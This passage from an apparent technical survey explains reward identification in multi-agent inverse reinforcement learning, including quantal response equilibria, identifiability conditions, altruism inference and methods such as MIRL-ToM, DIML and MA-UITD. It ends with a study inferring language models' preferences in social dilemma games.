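
To shrink the feasible reward set, the observer has to assume more about how the agents make mistakes or what form their rewards take, or observe them with other partners or under other rules. More data on the same agents playing the same policies doesn't shrink it.

### What mistakes reveal

Under quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the log-ratio of two action probabilities measures how much worse the less likely action is, averaged over the other agents' actions. For example, if an agent splits 73/27 between two actions at temperature 1, their expected payoffs differ by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$.

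*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* works out when such differences determine the rewards in two-player zero-sum games. In a one-shot game where the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $mn$ unknown payoffs, and the log-ratios supply $(m-1)+(n-1)$ equations. With five actions each, that is 25 unknowns and 8 equations. The paper therefore assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features,

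$$Q(a, b) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \theta_k\, \phi_k(a, b),$$

so that the observer has to find only the $d$ weights. The equations are linear in the weights, and they have a unique solution exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank $d$, meaning that $d$ of the equations are independent.

Take a penalty kick. The kicker shoots left with probability $\mu$, and the goalkeeper dives to that side with probability $\nu$. The kicker's payoff is $\theta_1$ if the goalkeeper goes the wrong way, plus $\theta_2$ for shooting left, which is the kicker's stronger side. The goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of this. At temperature 1, the two log-ratios give

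$$\theta_1 (1 - 2\nu) + \theta_2 = \ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}, \qquad \theta_1 (2\mu - 1) = \ln \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

If the kicker shoots left 55% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 60% of the time, the second equation gives $\theta_1 \approx 4$, and the first then gives $\theta_2 \approx 1$. Most of the evidence that the kicker is stronger on the left comes from the goalkeeper, who dives left more often than the kicker shoots left.

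If the kicker has no stronger side, both players choose left and right equally often. The second equation then becomes $0 = 0$, and the first reduces to $\theta_2 = 0$. Any value of $\theta_1$ fits, including negative ones, so the observer can't tell whether the kicker is trying to score.

When the rank condition fails like this, the paper's method returns a set of weights instead of a single answer. The set would otherwise be unbounded, so the observer has to limit the size of the weights in advance. With a limit of 10, the set for the symmetric kick contains every $\theta_1$ from −10 to 10. Another option in the paper is to pick the smallest weights that fit, which here would be $\theta_1 = 0$, meaning that nothing is at stake in the kick.

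In a Markov game, the log-ratios give differences in action values, which include future rewards. The method first recovers the action values at each step, then subtracts the expected value of the next state to get the immediate reward. To recover the reward at a given step, the observer therefore needs enough independent equations at that step and at every later step of the episode.

The features also have to rule out potential shaping, which changes action values by an amount that depends only on the state and so cancels whenever actions are compared. If the features can express such an amount, the rank condition fails. Strictly speaking, it always fails in the paper's Markov setting, because the paper assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the same features. Probabilities add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 everywhere. This constant also cancels,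 so the rank is at most $d-1$. At best, the rewards are unique up to a constant at each step, which doesn't affect behaviour.

### Does noise make the equilibrium unique?

An observer who knows the rewards may still not know which equilibrium the agents will play. Assuming that they play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) solves this problem in zero-sum games, which have only one QRE, but other games can have several. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) incorrectly states that there is only one QRE for any reward function.

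Suppose two agents each choose one of two options and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If each chooses the first option with probability $p$, that option is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ more than the other. At temperature $T$, a QRE must satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2p-1)/T}}.$$

One solution is $p = 0.5$, where the right-hand side has slope $1/(2T)$. When $T$ is below 1/2, the right-hand side is steeper there than the left-hand side, and two more solutions appear. At $T = 0.25$ the three equilibria are at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

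Villin and Dimitrakakis's model can still reward matching, even though an agent's reward there depends only on the state and its own action. The rules of the game can make a match lead to a state that gives both agents a reward of 1 on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, there are then three equilibria whenever the temperature is below 0.45.

Having several equilibria makes behaviour harder to predict from recovered rewards. It also makes the scores unreliable in any method that computes a candidate reward's QRE and compares it with the data. If the agents play the equilibrium at 0.98 and the program finds the one at 0.02, the true reward will score very poorly.

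Having several equilibria does no harm to an observer who inverts the observed policy directly, because the log-ratio equations hold at every QRE. Suppose the observer doesn't know that a match pays 1 and sees both agents choose the first option 97.9% of the time at $T = 0.25$. From the log-ratio, the observer infers that this option is worth 0.96 more than the other. Dividing by $2p - 1 = 0.958$ gives the correct payment of about 1. If the agents play $p = 0.5$, however, the difference in value and $2p - 1$ are both zero, and the payment could be anything. How much the observer learns therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents play.

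The observer should also avoid mixing data from different equilibria. If half the pairs have settled on the first option and half on the second, the pooled frequencies are 50–50 and the observer can't infer the stakes from them, although either half alone would have been enough.

### Changing the rules and changing the company

Economists often derive the softmax formula by assuming that each agent receives small random shocks to its payoffs that nobody else sees. In the preprint *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) use such a model to work out which changes in circumstances would let an observer determine an agent's rewards. They assume the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, and that the agent's reward function stays the same throughout.

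Two kinds of change give the observer different information about an agent's reward. If the other agents change their policies, the observer learns how the reward depends on their actions. If the transition law changes, so that the same actions lead to different next states, the observer can detect potential-based reward shaping. The observer needs both kinds of change when the reward may depend in any way on the state and everyone's actions.

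An example with two rooms shows why. A is in the library or the lounge and decides each hour whether to stay or move. B either talks or keeps quiet, with a probability that depends on the room. Suppose A's reward includes a bonus that doesn't depend on A's own action. In the library, the bonus is −1 if B is quiet and +1 if B talks. In the lounge, it is −0.6 if B is quiet and +2.4 if B talks. The table gives the average bonus under three possible policies for B.

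| B's policy | B talks in the library | B talks in the lounge | A's average bonus in the library | A's average bonus in the lounge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the first two policies, A can expect the same bonus in both rooms, so the bonus gives A no reason to choose one over the other, and no change in the transition law would reveal it. Under the third policy, the lounge is better, and A's movements will show that.

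The same reasoning gives the number of policies needed. Suppose there are $M$ states, and that A's reward depends on the others' joint action through $K$ features. Describing a bonus of this kind takes $MK$ numbers. It stays hidden under a given policy of the others if its average is the same in all $M$ states, which is $M-1$ equations. After $E$ policies, at least $MK - (M-1)E$ dimensions of hidden bonuses are left. One of these is always the harmless constant, so the observer needs at least

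$$E = \left\lceil \frac{MK - 1}{M - 1} \right\rceil$$

policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. Liu and Lin prove that this many are also enough if the observer sees them under two suitable transition laws.

With two rooms and an unrestricted reward, $M = K = 2$ and the formula gives three policies. The reward has eight unknown values, one for each combination of room, A's action and B's action. Each policy gives two equations, one per room, so three policies under one transition law give six. In a numerical example of this size, Liu and Lin found that all six equations were independent, which left two dimensions undetermined: the constant and one direction of potential shaping. Adding a second transition law raised the number of independent equations to seven, leaving only the constant undetermined.

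Assumptions about the reward can greatly reduce the number of policies needed. With at least 32 states and five other agents who have two actions each, an unrestricted reward has $K = 32$ and requires 33 policies. If each of the other agents affects A's reward separately, with no joint effects, $K = 6$ and seven policies are enough.

Such restrictions can also make the second transition law unnecessary, because a shaped version of the reward usually depends on the others' actions in ways that the features can't express. Using only one law requires more policies, however. For example, with ten states, two actions for A and $K = 6$, it requires at least twelve policies instead of seven.

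### When the goal is identified but hardly measurable

Liu and Lin's counts show when the equations have a unique solution, but not how precisely a finite sample determines it. For example, three policies under which B talks 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time may satisfy the rank condition, but the differences in A's behaviour would be tiny and so hard to estimate from a finite sample.

The penalty kick has this weakness too, because the solution requires dividing by $2\mu - 1 = 0.1$. After 100 kicks, the 95% interval for the probability of shooting left runs from about 0.45 to 0.65, which includes 0.5, where the stakes can't be identified.

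Joint effects of several agents are even harder to measure. Suppose A likes it when B and C make the same choice about coming to the canteen. A gets +1 if both come or both stay away and −1 if only one comes. If B and C decide independently, with probabilities $p_B$ and $p_C$, the average is

$$(2p_B - 1)(2p_C - 1).$$

The joint signal is zero when the others each come half the time. When each comes 60% of the time, it is 0.04, whereas a comparable effect of B alone would be 0.2. At 51%, the two numbers are 0.0004 and 0.02, so making the others' policies ten times more alike shrinks the joint signal a hundredfold.

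Liu and Lin prove this in general. If the others' policies all lie within a distance $\eta$ of a baseline, and A's reward includes joint effects of up to $d$ agents, the weakest signal is at most a constant times $\eta^d$. Observing more policies within the same range, or more transition laws, doesn't raise this limit. The data needed for a given precision therefore grows as $1/\eta^{2d}$. The table gives both requirements for five other agents with two actions each.

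| How A's reward depends on the five others | Policies needed (two transition laws, at least 32 states) | Data needed if the policies vary ten times less |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | the same |
| Only on how many are active, linearly | 3 | 100 times as much |
| Separate effect of each | 7 | 100 times as much |
| Separate effects and effects of pairs | 17 | 10,000 times as much |
| In any way | 33 | 10 billion times as much |

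The last column describes how the precision scales when the policies are close together, so it doesn't predict the precision for any particular dataset. The limit also depends on the other agents acting independently given the state. If they followed a shared signal, B and C could coordinate their visits without either visiting more often, and the joint effect would be easier to see.

In simulations of a market-entry game with one rival and 2,000 markets, Liu and Lin varied only how much the rival's policies differed. The 95% interval for the best-measured effect involving the rival was 0.30 wide at a spread of 0.40, but 8.77 wide at a spread of 0.02. The interval for an effect that didn't involve the rival stayed about 0.11 wide.

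Liu and Lin then studied real data on whether American Airlines flew a route, treating Southwest as the rival. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes between 2016 and 2019. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so there are few observations of American's behaviour without Southwest. Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and distance, hoping that Southwest's policy would differ between them. The resulting equations had rank 42 out of 48, so the observer could in principle identify many of the effects, including some that involve Southwest.

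However, the 95% interval for the best-measured of these was 52.7 units wide, on a scale where all of American's observed behaviour spans 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much information. A model in which American's reward ignores Southwest also passed the test of fit. But Southwest's behaviour varied so little that the test could easily miss an effect, so the result doesn't show that American was indifferent to its rival.

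Even the variation that Liu and Lin found may be partly spurious. They divided the data into groups and states in five ways, and in three of these the differences in Southwest's policy between groups were no larger than expected from sampling noise. The groups also contain different kinds of routes, so Southwest's average behaviour can differ between groups even if its policy on each kind of route is the same everywhere. Such differences give no information about American's goals. Liu and Lin present the exercise as a check on the data, not as an estimate of American's rewards.

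Liu and Lin also warn against the usual way of computing confidence intervals, which treats the estimated policies and transition law as exact. In 40 simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, conventional 95% intervals for the effects of rivals contained the true value only 75% to 78% of the time. Their method, which accounts for estimation error in the policies and transition law, covered the true rewards in 95% of the simulations.

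### Telling self-interest from altruism

In the box example, A pushed a box to the left, where B turned out to want it. The probability that A was helping was 0.37, and the probability that A simply wanted the box on the left was 0.40. Pairing A with a different partner can separate these explanations. Suppose A later pushes the box right when paired with C, and C then walks right. With the same error rates as before, the probability that A is a helper rises to 0.59. If A instead pushes left again and C walks right, the probability that A just wants the box on the left rises to 0.60.

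Villin and Dimitrakakis develop this idea for Markov games. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ maximises

$$R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s, a_k),$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $\rho_i$ is its social weight. They assume that the agents know one another's rewards, and that an agent has the same social weight towards everybody. Someone who helps friends and hinders strangers doesn't fit the model.

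If the observer sees only one group in quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent $i$'s own reward $r_i$ remains ambiguous up to potential shaping, even if the observer already knows the social weights. Seeing agent $i$ in a second group can help because its new partners act differently, which changes what its actions lead to. If the difference is large enough, which Villin and Dimitrakakis express as a rank condition, the observer can determine how $r_i$ depends on the agent's actions.

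The reward of a purely selfish agent is then known up to a constant. If the agent cares about others, its own reward may still be uncertain by an amount that varies from state to state, because the observer could offset such a change by adjusting the partners' rewards. To remove this ambiguity, the observer has to see every agent in two suitable groups. In their main theorem, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this determines all the social weights exactly and all the agents' own rewards up to a constant. It requires only three groups and one more agent than the game has places. In a two-player game, the observer could watch A with B, B with C, and A with C.

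This doesn't contradict Liu and Lin, who say that changing the other agents' policies can't remove potential shaping, because Villin and Dimitrakakis don't let an agent's reward depend on what the others do. For a selfish agent with such a reward, Liu and Lin's count under a single transition law is two policies, which agrees with the two groups.

Villin and Dimitrakakis say this restriction loses no generality, because the state can include anything about the agents' interaction that matters for rewards. But adding such information to the state can bring the ambiguity back. If the state records each agent's last action, for example, an agent that gets a reward of 10 for pressing a button behaves exactly like one that instead gets 11.1 on the next step for having pressed it (with $\gamma = 0.9$). This is true for any partner, so no choice of groups can satisfy the rank condition. Liu and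 Lin likewise find that when the state records past actions, some ambiguity remains however many policies the observer sees.

The theorem also needs an unstated condition, that the partners' average reward differs between states. In the preprint of the same title, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) rely on this difference to argue that a change in $\rho_i$ would alter agent $i$'s behaviour. If the partners get the same reward everywhere, agent $i$ can't help or hinder them, so any social weight fits its behaviour. The groups could still satisfy the rank condition, since partners who want nothing for themselves may behave differently if one likes agent $i$ and another dislikes it.

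Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods for applying the idea to finite data. The direct method computes a QRE for every candidate set of rewards and social weights, then calculates how probable the observed actions are under that QRE. Multiple equilibria can disrupt this calculation. The two-step method first infers which policies the agents are likely to be following, then favours rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a softmax response to the others' policies. It doesn't compute an equilibrium, so it needs less computation and isn't affected by the number of equilibria.

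They tested both on random three-player games with 512 states, drawing the players from a pool of four agents. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or spread over the four possible groups. For comparison, they adapted two methods that learn from a single group, MA-AIRL and the more recent MAMQL, which is based on Q-learning. The table shows the error in the inferred social weights, scaled so that random guessing gives an error of 1.

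| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

The two-step method did much better with several groups than with one. The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with several, which is surprising if one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its prior assumptions about which rewards are likely may have helped, and the simulated agents did play a QRE, as the method assumes. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where its results got worse with more trajectories. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that QREs are harder to fit to larger datasets.

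Their second test used a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work at a time. The chefs have different rewards for cooking and delivering, and all are slightly antisocial, with social weights between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 trajectories, the researchers replaced one chef with a program that used these rewards and a social weight they set between −8 and 8. They then measured how well the remaining chef did, compared with having a partner that knew the true rewards. The two-step method's error was 0.025 with data from all three pairs and 0.330 with data from one pair. MAMQL's error was 0.450, and raising the social weight of a partner built on its rewards didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm, since a program designed to help its partner can get in the way if it uses the wrong rewards for that partner.

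In both tests, the simulated agents fitted the altruism model, so the results show that the two-step method can recover social weights when the model is right, but not whether the model describes people.

### How much data is needed

An observer who uses log-ratios learns most from an agent that makes some mistakes but not too many. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and the observer wants to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.1. The usual large-sample formula gives the approximate number of choices the observer needs to see.

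| $\lambda$ (inverse temperature) | Probability of the better action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 600 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the agent chooses almost at random, so its preference is hard to detect. At $\lambda = 10$ it takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, so most samples would contain no mistakes, and the observer would know which action is better but not by how much.

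*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives error bounds for whole games. In a one-shot zero-sum game that meets the rank condition, the sum of the squared errors in the recovered payoffs is at most of the order

$$\frac{m^2 + n^2}{N}$$

after $N$ rounds, leaving out a term for how confident the observer wants to be. Doubling both players' number of actions therefore quadruples the data needed for the same bound. If the rank condition fails, the estimated set of weights approaches the true feasible set, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Halving the error takes four times as much data, which is the usual rate for quantities estimated from frequencies.

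Under exact Nash equilibrium, the observer has to tell rare actions from unused ones. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) removes this problem by giving every action a positive probability. But very small probabilities still make the inference slow, because their logarithms are hard to estimate.

The bound for Markov games makes this explicit. The error again falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, but the guarantee applies only if $T$ is at least

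$$\frac{16 \max(m, n)}{C\, \xi^2} \ln \frac{4HS}{\delta}.$$

Here $C$ is the smallest probability of being in any given state at any given step, $\xi$ is the smallest probability of any action, $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ is the number of states, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For a small game with 50 states, ten steps and five actions each, where no state or action has a probability below 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee starts at about 850 million episodes. That number is sufficient, but a real observer may need far fewer. If the rarest action becomes ten times rarer, the threshold rises a hundredfold.

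The guarantee also fails altogether if the agents never visit some state at some step. To avoid this, the paper considers the assumption that the policies follow a softmax formula with a limited number of parameters. The observer can then combine evidence from all the states instead of estimating each one separately. The resulting bound on the error in the policies is an average over the states the agents visit, so the estimates could still be inaccurate in states the agents seldom reach.

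## What if the agents are not playing an equilibrium?

Equilibrium methods assume that every agent predicts the others correctly. Even in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), agents have to know how often the others will take each action, including mistaken ones. Colleagues who have worked together for years may come close to this, but strangers usually don't.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) gives three reasons to doubt the equilibrium assumption for teams. The members may be meeting for the first time, they may draw wrong conclusions from one another's noisy behaviour, and they keep adapting to each other during the task, so nobody's policy stays fixed.

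### When a wrong belief looks like a strange goal

Suppose A is at the doorway, wants to reach the far side, and expects B to hold back. But B keeps walking. A pushes forward twice, jamming the door both times, and then gives way.

The observer considers whether A's goal is to reach the far side, with a reward of 10 as before, or to delay B, with a reward of 1 for every jam. B keeps walking whatever A does, and $\lambda = 2$. The table gives the probability of each of A's actions under each goal, and splits the first goal by what A expects B to do.

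| What A does | Wants far side, knows B will walk on | Wants far side, expects B to hold back until the second jam | Wants to hold B up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pushes again | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gives way | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| All three steps | 0.023 | 0.65 | 0.092 |

An observer who assumes equilibrium leaves out the middle column. If this observer starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, the odds that A is trying to obstruct B are 28 to 1 after the second push and still 4 to 1 after A gives way. An observer who leaves out the first column instead, and starts out thinking a mistaken A is as likely as an obstructive one, ends up favouring the far side as A's goal by 7 to 1.

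However, allowing for mistaken beliefs makes goals harder to infer. During the two pushes, the mistaken A and the obstructive A behave identically, so the observer learns nothing about which of them it is watching. In the canteen example, an A who values B's company at 2 and expects B on 80% of days goes exactly as often as an A who values it at 3.2 and expects B on half the days. If beliefs can be anything, an observer can infer very little about goals from behaviour, so a usable method has to restrict what the agents may believe.

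### MIRL-ToM: working out what each agent believed

Wu and colleagues assume that the agents form their beliefs by watching one another. Each starts with a short list of reward functions that a teammate might have, called profiles, and updates their probabilities as the task goes on. The method, MIRL-ToM (multi-agent IRL via theory of mind), has two phases. To infer A's reward, the observer does the following:

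1. Write down the profiles that A might consider for B, with a prior probability for each.
2. Go through the trajectory and, after each of B's actions, update the probabilities with Bayes' rule: $b_{t+1}(m) \propto \pi_B^m(a_B^t \mid s^t)\, b_t(m)$, where $\pi_B^m$ is how B would act under profile $m$. This gives A's estimated beliefs at every step.
3. Guess weights for the features of A's own reward, and compute how A would act if it expected B to behave according to those beliefs.
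4. Simulate A's behaviour and compare how often each feature occurs with how often it occurs in the recording. Adjust the weights and return to step 3 until the two agree.

The observer then repeats the procedure for B. In the first two steps, the observer does inverse planning on A's behalf. The last two are single-agent maximum-entropy IRL, much like Fu and colleagues' reduction to $N$ single-agent problems. Fu and colleagues put the partner's actual policy into A's environment, whereas Wu and colleagues put in the policy A would have expected at that moment.

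The researchers tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task. A Medic and an Explorer search a grid for victims, and both must be in the same place to evacuate one. The Medic can call for help. The researchers chose both agents' reward weights, recorded 16 trajectories of 25 steps, and tried several assumptions about what the agents believed. The table shows the results for the Explorer. The last row adds up the differences between recorded and simulated feature counts. It isn't zero even for the true weights, because the simulations are random.

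| | True weights | Explorer knows the Medic's goals | Profiles: true, opposite, no goals | Profiles: no goals, task only, social only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the Medic's calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Difference in behaviour | 2.25 | 3.06 | 2.13 | 1.26 |

All three sets of inferred weights reproduce the Explorer's behaviour about as well as the true ones, but they differ completely in how much the Explorer cares about the Medic's calls. The Medic's inferred weights varied less between conditions, but each time they put about a quarter of the total on waiting, where the true figure was 0.03.

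Wu and colleagues also fixed each agent's belief at the opposite of its teammate's true goals, and the weights never settled. An agent who expects its partner to work against the rescue would not behave like the recorded one, so the simulated feature counts didn't match the recorded ones. This mismatch changed the weights drastically from one round to the next. An observer could take such a failure as a sign that the assumed beliefs are badly wrong, but might not notice a slightly wrong belief.

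In a final test, the recorded agents had to infer each other's goals during the task. With the recovered rewards, the difference in behaviour was 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer, close to the differences that random variation alone had produced earlier. Wu and colleagues compared only behaviour and did not run a method that assumes known goals on the same recordings, so the test doesn't show how much the agents' beliefs contributed to the result.

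Another way to restrict beliefs is to limit how deeply agents reason about one another. In level-$k$ reasoning, a level-0 agent follows some simple rule, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on. Ullman and colleagues' help-or-hinder model fixes these levels in advance, with the Small agent at level 1 and the Large agent at level 2. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) instead infers each person's level together with the reward, and applies the method to driving data.

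### Agents that are still learning

Agents who are new to a game change their policies as they learn which actions give higher payoffs. Their behaviour during this period contains information that settled behaviour lacks, although equilibrium methods treat the period as a nuisance. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this information to infer a payoff rule from the actions of agents who are learning to respond to it.

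Their model gives every agent a score for each of its actions. After each round, the agent moves each score towards what that action would have paid, given what the others just did:

$$q_i^{t+1}(a_i) = (1-\alpha)\, q_i^t(a_i) + \alpha\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^t).$$

Here $u_i$ is the unknown payoff, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the agent learns. The agent then picks its next action by applying the softmax formula to its scores, or occasionally at random.

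Suppose two drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel every day. A's scores start out equal, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, and B takes the bridge on Monday. If A's probability of taking the bridge falls to 0.27 on Tuesday, the bridge's score must be 0.5 lower than the tunnel's. The bridge would therefore have paid A 1 less than the tunnel on Monday, with B on it. A day when B takes the tunnel provides the same comparison for that case. With a settled pair who choose independently, the observer would see only A's response to B's average habits, as at the canteen. (In practice the observer sees A's choice and not its probability, so one Tuesday is far from enough.)

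DIML represents the payoff rule as a neural network. It replays the recorded rounds with a guessed rule, calculates how probable the agents' next actions were, and adjusts the network to make them more probable.

An and Du call the payoff rule a mechanism, and their examples include road tolls, bonuses for gig workers and the ranking rules of advertising platforms. One function takes the joint action and returns every agent's payoff. This is mathematically similar to a list of reward functions, but the interpretation is different. If drivers avoid a bridge because of a toll, new drivers will avoid it too, and they will come back if the city abolishes the toll. If the drivers dislike bridges, neither prediction follows. DIML assumes the first explanation and attributes all the agents' incentives to the mechanism, whereas the other methods attribute them to the agents' private goals.

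The method also recovers only differences between the payoffs for an agent's own actions. If B's use of the bridge lowers A's payoff by 5 whatever A does, A's choices don't reveal that loss. An and Du suggest using such methods to audit platforms for fairness, but actions alone don't determine how much each participant earns overall.

The tests of DIML used simulated learners. In a game with four agents and a randomly generated payoff network, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that fits a separate number to every joint action. In games with congestion tolls or subsidies for public goods, a model given the form of the rule did best, with almost no error, and DIML came reasonably close. The recovered payoff differences remained accurate with up to 300 agents.

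DIML's weak point is the learning rule it assumes. When An and Du gave it wrong learning parameters, it poorly predicted how the agents would behave with different parameters in every environment where they tried this. This is partly expected, because halving the assumed $\lambda$ roughly doubles the inferred payoffs. The model also assumes that agents know the payoffs they would have received from actions they didn't take. A driver can perhaps look up the traffic on the other route, but a gig worker may not know what another shift would have earned.

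### Pedestrians at a crossing

In all these tests the researchers knew the true rewards because they had chosen them. With people and animals, nobody knows them.

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) inferred a separate reward for each pedestrian at a busy university crossing, which they recorded with a laser scanner. Each reward weighs the distance to the person's destination, the distance to other people and the effort of changing course. The method still assumes an equilibrium, but with noisy agents, and uses a game solver to predict how everyone will walk. When the calculation fails, the method changes the assumed amount of noise until it works, so the model of people's mistakes depends partly on what makes the calculation work.

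They measured how far the predicted paths were from the real ones. At the crossing, the average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.40 for single-agent IRL and 0.29 for the best of the neural networks that predict paths without inferring rewards. The error at the end of the path was 0.60 metres, compared with 0.80 for single-agent IRL. The abstract claims more than a twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on this dataset, but these figures show a factor of about 1.5 or less. The claim fits the average over all six datasets in the comparison better (0.23 against 0.50).

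The crossing data have another problem. Chandra and colleagues recorded 20 usable paths, five from each direction, and combined them in every possible way to make 500 three-person scenes. Many of these scenes presumably put together people who were never at the crossing at the same time, and so weren't reacting to each other.

### Leaders and followers among mice

Biologists usually have a fixed set of recordings and no simulator that behaves like a mouse. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation. It needs no transition function, doesn't try out policies, and can handle continuous movement.

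The main assumption is that an agent's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, $r_i(s') = \Phi(s')^{\top} w_i$, where $\Phi$ is a set of learned features shared by all agents and $w_i$ is how much agent $i$ values each. The state includes everyone's position, so an agent can value being near another, but it can't value an action for its own sake. At the doorway, the state is the same after a jam as after both people wait, so this kind of reward can't represent a dislike of collisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the state can record the last action where necessary, but this may bring back ambiguity, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model. The benefit of the assumption is that it excludes most potential shaping, because a shaped reward usually depends on the state an agent leaves as well as the one it enters.

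For every state and action, MA-UITD learns how much of each feature the agent can expect in the future, written $\Psi_i(s, a_i)$. The value of an action is then $\Psi_i(s, a_i)^{\top} w_i$. Training has two aims. The actions that the agent took should have higher values than alternatives, and the expected features should be consistent from one recorded step to the next:

$$\Psi_i(s, a_i) \approx \Phi(s') + \gamma\, \Psi_i(s', a_i').$$

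The recorded next state $s'$ already reflects what the other agents did and how the world responded, so the method needs no separate model of either.

In principle, MA-UITD can work with any belief an agent has about its partners, correct or not. In practice, Zhang and colleagues set each agent's belief equal to its partners' recorded behaviour. If every agent makes softmax choices and predicts the others correctly, the agents are in a QRE, so this estimation method reintroduces an equilibrium assumption that the general theory does not make. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards together for future work.

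The experiments compared the method with MA-AIRL and MAMQL on three simulated games with known rewards. In Spread, two agents cover two landmarks. In Push, one agent heads for a landmark while an adversary gets in its way. In Gems, each agent can collect its own gem for 1 point, or both can collect a shared one for 6. The table shows the linear correlation between inferred and true rewards when agents choose from a fixed list of moves.

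| | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, other agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Zhang and colleagues tested continuous movement only with MA-UITD, and the correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary in Push to 0.83 in Spread.

They then applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone together to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred reward depended mostly on their own location, while the followers' rose steeply when they were close to their partner. The difference at close range was statistically significant (p = 0.026), though there were only five pairs.

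The follower may not enjoy company at all. The task rewards the mice only when both are in the same zone, so a follower that wanted only this reward, and relied on its partner to choose the zone, would also stay close. Zhang and colleagues restricted the inferred reward function to the two positions and the distance between them. It has no separate term for the task reward, so this motive could easily appear in it as a taste for proximity. They therefore claim only to have found reward functions that are compatible with the behaviour, not the true ones.

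### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers can tell language models what goals to pursue and have them play thousands of games under controlled conditions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers objectives from the play of three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). The models played a public goods game, a game in which players pay to avert a shared loss, and a game in which players harvest a common resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds.

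Cooperation in such games may come from concern for the other player, from the hope of getting something in return, or from a wrong idea of what the other player will do. Abels and colleagues reduced the last problem by using a scripted partner and disclosing its rule in the prompt. They modelled what the language model wants as

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env} E\right\},$$

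where $X$ is its own money, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is an environmental outcome. They estimated these weights together with five numbers that describe imperfect decisions: the precision of choices, the discounting of later rounds, and the tendencies to plan only one step ahead, to repeat the previous action and to choose at random. A stingy contribution can then count as evidence of selfishness or of short-sightedness, and the uncertainty between them carries over to the estimated weights.

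Without instructions about what to value, all three models acted almost entirely for their own payoff in the games, with $\theta_a$ close to zero. In a separate set of 15 choice tasks (ten established and five new), the same models weighted their own and the other party's money about equally. An observer who relied on the choice tasks would have expected much more generous play in the games.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models personas with intended weights, such as caring only about the environment. The inferred weights matched the intended ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. But for the purely environmental persona, whose intended weight was 1, the method inferred 0.98 in the shared-loss game and only 0.42 in the common-resource game. Either the models didn't follow the instruction in the common-resource game or the method inferred the wrong weight,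 and we can't tell which from this comparison alone.

A language model's sampling temperature, set by whoever runs the model, controls how random its output is. According to *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a $\lambda$ fitted to the model's choices reflects both this setting and the model's preferences. Raising the temperature may therefore make the model's preference for an outcome look weaker even though the preference hasn't changed.

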